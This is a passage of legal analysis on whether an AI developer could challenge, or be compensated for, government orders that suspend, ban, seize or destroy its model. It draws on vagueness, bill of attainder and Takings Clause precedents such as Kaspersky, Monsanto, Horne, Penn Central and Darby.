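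Anthropic would have had little success with a vagueness claim against the June directive, because an order to give no foreign national access is clear, though harsh. *Fox* would have helped the company if Commerce had tried to penalise it for serving foreigners before June 12, since the department had said for years that remote use of software was not an export.

The conditions for lifting an order are more likely to be vague. Lutnick's phrase "appropriate safeguards" does not specify which attacks a developer's filters must stop or how reliably. Determined users can sometimes get around any filter, so a developer told only to make its model safe cannot know when it has complied.

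The government would reply that courts tolerate looser wording in business regulation, partly because a company can ask the agency to clarify the wording. It could add that the Supreme Court found terms such as "training" clear enough in *Humanitarian Law Project*. These are good arguments if the agency answers in writing and stands by its answers. But courts expect more precision from rules that restrict speech.

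### Laws that name one company

If Congress halted a model by statute, the developer could not object to the lack of a hearing, because legislatures do not have to hold one before passing a law. But the Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a particular person or group without a trial. In 1946 the Supreme Court struck down one that cut off the pay of three named federal employees whom Congress suspected of subversion. The ban limits legislatures, so it would not have helped Anthropic against Lutnick's letter.

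Kaspersky Lab, an antivirus company based in Moscow, argued that Congress had unconstitutionally punished it by banning federal agencies from using its products in 2017. Experts had warned that Russia could use the software to get into government computers, even without the company's cooperation. The law plainly singled out one company, so the D.C. Circuit had to decide in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018) whether it was a punishment. Judges consider whether a law resembles historical punishments, whether it reasonably serves some other purpose, and whether the legislative record shows an intent to punish. They give the most weight to purpose, and may infer that Congress meant to punish if the burden is far out of proportion to the stated purpose.

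Judge David Tatel thought removing Kaspersky's software was an ordinary response to a security risk. He assumed that the ban on bills of attainder protects companies, but reasoned that a reputation for disloyalty hurts a human being in ways it cannot hurt a corporation. He also emphasised that everyone outside the federal government could still buy the software.

A law that took one AI model off the market would leave the developer with no customers for it. The developer's case would be stronger still if rival models had the same abilities, or if the developer could not end the ban by changing the model. But under Kaspersky, Congress may deal with the most urgent threat first. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit rejected TikTok's claim that the law against it was a bill of attainder, although that law affected the app's whole American audience. One reason was that a sale would lift the ban. A statute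 that let a model return once it passed a safety test would probably survive a bill of attainder challenge for a similar reason.

### What a successful claim achieves

A developer that wins on due process usually gets a better procedure, and its model may stay offline in the meantime. The D.C. Circuit left Hesai's 2024 listing in place while the Pentagon corrected its mistake, and by then the Pentagon had relisted the company. The court had done the same in 2010 when the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group, challenged its listing as a terrorist organisation. The State Department delisted the group in 2012, after the court set a deadline for a decision.

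CFIUS's interim restrictions on the wind farms lasted only 57 days before the President replaced them with his own order. The D.C. Circuit still let Ralls challenge them after they had ended, because nobody could finish a lawsuit in that time and the same thing might happen to the company again. Anthropic could have made this argument about its 18-day restriction if it could have shown that another such letter was likely.

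Companies can gain more by proving that the government's reasons were wrong. On August 7, 2026, Judge James Boasberg blocked the Pentagon from enforcing its listing of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese biotechnology company, after finding all three of its reasons factually deficient, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). WuXi sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress has exempted export decisions from most of that law. A developer under an export order can demand to see the government's reasons, but because of that exemption it cannot easily get a judge to reject them as mistaken. It could still use the reasons as evidence that officials were restricting speech or punishing a critic.

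## Whether the government must pay

A developer may still have a claim for money after a court upholds a halt order or the government lifts it. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes, can apply even to an order that was lawful and necessary. The clause plainly applies when officials seize land for a road, but it is much less certain to apply when they forbid a company to sell its software, and most precedents favour the government.

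### Money instead of an injunction

Under the Tucker Act, an owner who wants more than $10,000 from the federal government for a taking sues in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money, but it generally cannot stop an agency from enforcing an order. District courts can, but they rarely do so on the basis of a takings claim. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a trial judge had blocked parts of a pesticide law as an uncompensated taking. The Supreme Court reversed because the company could sue for payment afterwards and the Constitution does not require the government to pay first.

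The Court limited this rule to takings "duly authorized by law", so a developer that thinks officials had no power to halt its model can still ask a district judge for an injunction, as the steel companies did in *Youngstown*. But 28 U.S.C. § 1500 bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a compensation claim while the developer has another suit pending over the same facts. A developer would therefore normally fight the order first and claim compensation later, within a six-year time limit.

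### What the developer owns

Monsanto spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it gave to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to get its pesticides registered. Congress later let the agency publish much of this data and use it when judging competitors' applications. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property if state law treats them as property. A trade secret is valuable because its owner can keep others from using it, so the owner loses the property once competitors are allowed to use the secret, even if the data is still useful to the owner.

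Unpublished model weights fit this description well, since they are valuable partly because rivals do not have them. They are also easy to identify. Elon Musk's company xAI had difficulty identifying its secrets when it challenged a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law, partly because xAI had described its secrets too abstractly, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

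*Monsanto* helps a developer less against a halt order than against forced disclosure. When officials suspend a hosted model, the weights stay secret, and the developer loses the chance to sell the model's services. A ban on publishing weights also keeps them secret, although the developer wants to publish them. A developer that has already published its weights no longer has a trade secret in them.

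The developer has weaker claims to compensation for its other assets. It can use its chips to run different models. Its contracts count as property, but in 1923 the Supreme Court denied compensation to the Omnia company, whose contract to buy steel became worthless when the government requisitioned the mill's whole output during the First World War. The Court reasoned that the government had taken the steel but had only frustrated the contract. That precedent would be a serious problem for a customer like Legion LegalTech.

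Expected profits are an even weaker basis for a takings claim. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), traders in Native American artefacts could no longer sell objects containing eagle feathers, even those made with feathers obtained legally before the ban. The Supreme Court called lost future profits a "slender reed" for such a claim and noted that the traders could still keep the objects or charge people to see them. A developer can likewise keep a halted model and use it internally. Its profit forecasts are useful mainly as evidence of the model's value.

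### Seizing property and restricting its use

In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it takes personal property, just as when it takes land, according to SCOTUSblog's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). Officials had fined Marvin and Laura Horne, who grew raisins in California, for refusing to set aside part of their crop for the government under a federal programme that propped up prices. In one year the required share was 47 percent. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that a limit on production might have cost the growers just as much without being this kind of taking, but here the government had claimed the raisins for itself.

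A halt order restricts what a developer may do with its model but does not transfer the model to the government, so the developer cannot rely on *Horne*. It could instead invoke the rule on total loss of value from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots, and two years later the state barred him from building houses on them. The Supreme Court held that a regulation that removes all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, unless existing property or nuisance law already ruled out that use.

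This rule probably does not cover AI models. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in *Lucas* that owners of goods should expect that new regulation might make their goods worthless, at least if the only profitable use of the goods is to sell them. A developer could reply that this remark does not quite describe its business, because it earns money by running its model rather than selling copies. It would still have to prove that the order left the model with no value.

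TikTok lost a takings claim in 2024, when it argued that the law requiring its sale would destroy its American business. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim because ByteDance could sell all or part of the business, and did not address whether the *Lucas* rule is limited to land. TikTok objected that Chinese export rules made a sale impractical, but the judges blamed China for that obstacle and refused to let a foreign adversary make an American law unconstitutional. TikTok also had code, users and a brand that it could sell without its recommendation system.

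A developer under a permanent ban would be worse off than TikTok in one respect, because a buyer could not offer the model to the public either. But the developer would keep its code, its brand and many of its customers, and the government would point to those. The TikTok ruling leaves room for a developer to argue that a partial loss is a taking. TikTok claimed only that the law was automatically a taking, so the judges did not weigh the factors that courts apply to a partial loss.

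Those factors come from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). Penn Central owned Grand Central Terminal and wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 storeys on top of it, but the city refused because the station was a landmark. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the city. It considered the economic impact on the owner, the interference with the owner's investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. Penn Central could still run the station profitably, and the Court measured its loss against the whole site, not just the airspace above the roof.

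### The government's best precedents

In October 1942, the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close to free their equipment and skilled miners for mining copper and other metals needed for the war. The order lasted until June 1945, and few miners moved to the other mines. The owners won in the Court of Claims, and the government estimated that it might owe $30 million to $60 million. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed nothing. The Court reasoned that the restriction was temporary, officials had not taken possession of the mines, and the losses seemed small compared with the lives and freedom that people give up in war without compensation.

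A suspension of hosted access closely resembles the order that closed the gold mines in *Central Eureka*, since the government wants an activity to stop and has no use for the property itself. In 1951, by contrast, the Court made the government pay for losses at a coal mine it had taken over to prevent a strike. But the decision in *Central Eureka* depended heavily on the war, and Commerce could not assume that a court would treat a software flaw the same way. The gold was also still in the ground when the order ended in 1945, whereas a model that came back after nearly three years would have almost no customers.

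In 1989, after a gunman killed five children at a school in Stockton, California, federal officials suspended and then revoked permits to import semi-automatic rifles, including those held by Mitchell Arms. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, rejected the company's claim for compensation. The court reasoned that the company's right to sell the rifles in the United States came from the permits, not from owning the rifles, and that the company knew the government could withdraw the permits. This is the best precedent for revoking an AI licence without compensation. It fits the June 2026 directive less well because Anthropic had not needed a permit to serve foreign users before the order.

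Two federal appeals courts have rejected claims for compensation over outright bans on bump stocks, attachments that let a rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. In December 2018 the federal firearms agency classed the devices as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit held that the government owed the owners no compensation. Congress had already banned new machine guns and let the agency interpret the ban, so the owners never had a secure right to keep a device that might fall under it. The Fourth Circuit had rejected a similar claim against Maryland's own ban a year earlier, reasoning that *Lucas* protects only land.

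No federal law has banned a class of AI models, so the government could not say that a developer's ownership was insecure from the start. The reasoning in *McCutchen* is also much weaker now, because the Supreme Court held in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) that bump stocks are not machine guns and that the agency that banned them had exceeded its powers.

### Compensation for an unlawful order

*Cargill* raises the question of whether a developer can be compensated for an export order that Commerce had no power to issue. Lack of power is developers' best argument against such an order on a hosted model, but the Supreme Court has said for more than a century that the United States pays only for takings it authorised. On a strict reading, a developer that proved the order unlawful would lose its right to compensation.

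The Federal Circuit rejected that reading in *Darby Development v. United States* (2024). During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention temporarily stopped landlords from evicting tenants. The Supreme Court thought it virtually certain that the agency had exceeded its powers, and landlords sued for their losses. A trial judge dismissed the case because Congress had not authorised the order, but the Federal Circuit revived it by two votes to one (Poist, 2025, *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry’s Moratorium Lawsuit Win*). It reasoned that the government can be liable when officials act within the normal scope of their duties, for instance by applying a statute in good faith, unless Congress has expressly forbidden the act or ruled out liability.

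The full court refused to rehear the case in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2025). Judge Timothy Dyk dissented, quoting eight Supreme Court opinions from 1903 to 1974. He added that English law in the 1760s made officials pay personally when they seized property without authority. He also argued that the majority had in effect borrowed its test from tort law, where Congress has deliberately shielded policy decisions from lawsuits. Judge Raymond Chen said the majority had followed the circuit's own precedent, but he called Dyk's interpretation reasonable and asked the Supreme Court to settle the question.

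Dyk's quotations are hard to explain away. His rule would also be odd, since the government would pay for some lawful orders but never for unlawful ones. An injunction partly remedies this, but it does not repay money an owner has already lost.

The Supreme Court did not decide the question because the government let its extended deadline to appeal, November 3, 2025, pass. The appeals court had decided only that the landlords had stated a valid claim, which they still had to prove in the Court of Federal Claims. Poist, who writes for a landlords' association, overstates the ruling by presenting it as holding that the moratorium was a taking.

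*Darby* binds that court, so a developer could now seek payment there even if hosted access is not an export. Lutnick cited a statute and a regulation, and officials would struggle to deny that they were trying to apply them. If the order were issued under IEEPA, however, a developer that proved a violation of the Berman Amendment might get an injunction but no compensation, because the amendment is an express prohibition.

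The landlords in *Darby* also had an easier claim than a developer would, because the order kept people living in their buildings, whereas a suspension of hosted access would not put anyone in the developer's data centre. Even under *Darby*, the developer would have to satisfy the *Penn Central* factors.

### A 19-day suspension and a permanent ban

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a model and plans to offer it for 500 days. Customers would pay $5 million a day and serving them would cost $2 million, leaving $3 million a day, or $1.5 billion in total. Using the model internally to write software and improve its successor is worth another $300 million, so the model is worth $1.8 billion on launch day. These invented figures ignore interest and tax.

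If the government suspends the model at launch for 19 days, the same length of time that Fable 5 was unavailable, the developer loses $57 million. If 5 percent of customers never come back, it loses about $72 million more over the remaining 481 days. A permanent ban would cost the developer all $1.5 billion from customers, but it could still use the model internally.

| | 19-day suspension | Permanent ban |
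|---|---|---|
| Loss while the model is unavailable | $57 million | $1.5 billion |
| Later loss from customers who left | $72 million | none |
| Total loss | $129 million | $1.5 billion |
| Share of the model's value | 7% | 83% |

The suspension's economic impact is not close to that of a taking. In a 2011 case about an apartment complex in New Orleans, the Federal Circuit considered an 18 percent loss too small and knew of no taking where property had lost less than half its value. The permanent ban would take more than half the model's value, but not all of it, so it is not the total loss that *Lucas* requires. The government would try to shrink the percentage by comparing the loss with the value of the whole company. If the company were worth $300 billion, the ban would cost it half of one percent. The developer has the better argument, because a model is a distinct asset and the Court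 in *Monsanto* looked at particular data rather than the company's whole pesticide business.

The $1 billion training cost matters mainly to the second factor, because it shows that the developer invested heavily expecting to sell the model. Whether that expectation was reasonable depends on what the government had said. Monsanto could expect secrecy only for data it had submitted between 1972 and 1978, when a statute promised secrecy. It had no such promise for earlier data, and officials had long regulated its industry. An AI developer in early 2026 could cite Commerce's published view that remote use of software is not an export, and the absence of any licensing law. Neither was a promise not to regulate AI, and some developers had asked for regulation. A company that starts training a model now has a weaker case, because it knows what happened to Fable 5.

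The character of the order also favours the government in both versions, because officials would be trying to prevent attacks and would not occupy or use anything. The developer's best counterargument would be that it alone bore the cost. The Supreme Court has said that the Takings Clause exists partly to stop the government from making a few people pay for something that benefits everyone. The gold mine order covered a whole industry, apart from small mines. An order that stopped one model while equally capable rivals stayed on sale would look more like the burden the clause is meant to prevent. The counterargument would fail if the model was more dangerous than the others.

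The developer would almost certainly receive no compensation for the suspension. Its claim over the permanent ban is serious, but it would probably lose that too if the government had good evidence of danger. If it won, the court would award the market value of what it lost, not the cost of training. That value might be well under $1.5 billion, because a buyer would have paid less for a model that could expose its owner to lawsuits.

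If a court treated the suspension as a temporary taking, it would probably award something like a fair rent for the 19 days. The lost $57 million is a rough guide to that amount. The $72 million from customers who left would be harder to recover. In 1949 the Supreme Court made the government pay for a laundry's lost customers, but in that case the Army had taken over the whole business and run it during the war.

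### Handing over or destroying the weights

A developer has a much stronger claim to payment if the government takes the weights for its own use. If the Pentagon had carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, and had demanded a copy of Claude's weights to run on military computers, *Horne* would have been a strong precedent for payment. Anthropic would have kept its own copy, but under *Monsanto* a trade secret is above all a right to keep others from using it. Anthropic could not have blocked the handover by arguing that military use is not a public use, because the Supreme Court accepts almost any public purpose. Compensation might have been modest, perhaps a licence fee, if the Pentagon kept the weights secret and did not compete with Anthropic.

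A licensing agency might instead demand the weights for testing before it approves a release. *Monsanto* supports such a demand, since the company had knowingly given up its data in return for permission to sell pesticides. Roberts limited that reasoning in *Horne*, writing that selling raisins is not a special benefit for which the government may demand part of growers' crops, and that raisins are "not dangerous pesticides". The agency would therefore probably have a stronger case for demanding the weights of a model that can break into computer networks than those of a small model that summarises documents. In either case, it would face less legal risk if it tested the weights on the developer's own machines or was legally bound to keep them secret.

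An order to destroy a model's weights would deprive the developer of them entirely without giving the government anything to use. Courts have often refused compensation for property the government destroyed in an emergency. As Japanese troops approached Manila in December 1941, the US Army blew up oil companies' storage terminals so that the enemy could not use them. The government paid for the fuel and vehicles, but in *United States v. Caltex* (1952) the Supreme Court held that it did not have to pay for the terminals. Officials could make a similar argument if foreign spies were about to steal a dangerous model.

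Without such an emergency, the government's argument against paying is much weaker. The developer could keep the weights on a computer with no network connection, and officials would have to explain why that was not enough. The bump stock owners had to destroy their property without compensation, but only because the court thought a federal law had limited their ownership from the beginning. A developer ordered to erase a lawful model would have a far better claim than one ordered to stop selling it. Erasure would also bring the developer's loss under the *Lucas* rule, if a court applied that rule to property other than land.

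The developer should still go to a district judge before it erases anything. Under *Monsanto*, the judge could not block the order merely as a taking if Congress had authorised the destruction and the developer could sue for payment. If Congress had not authorised it, the judge could block the order for lack of authority while the weights still existed.
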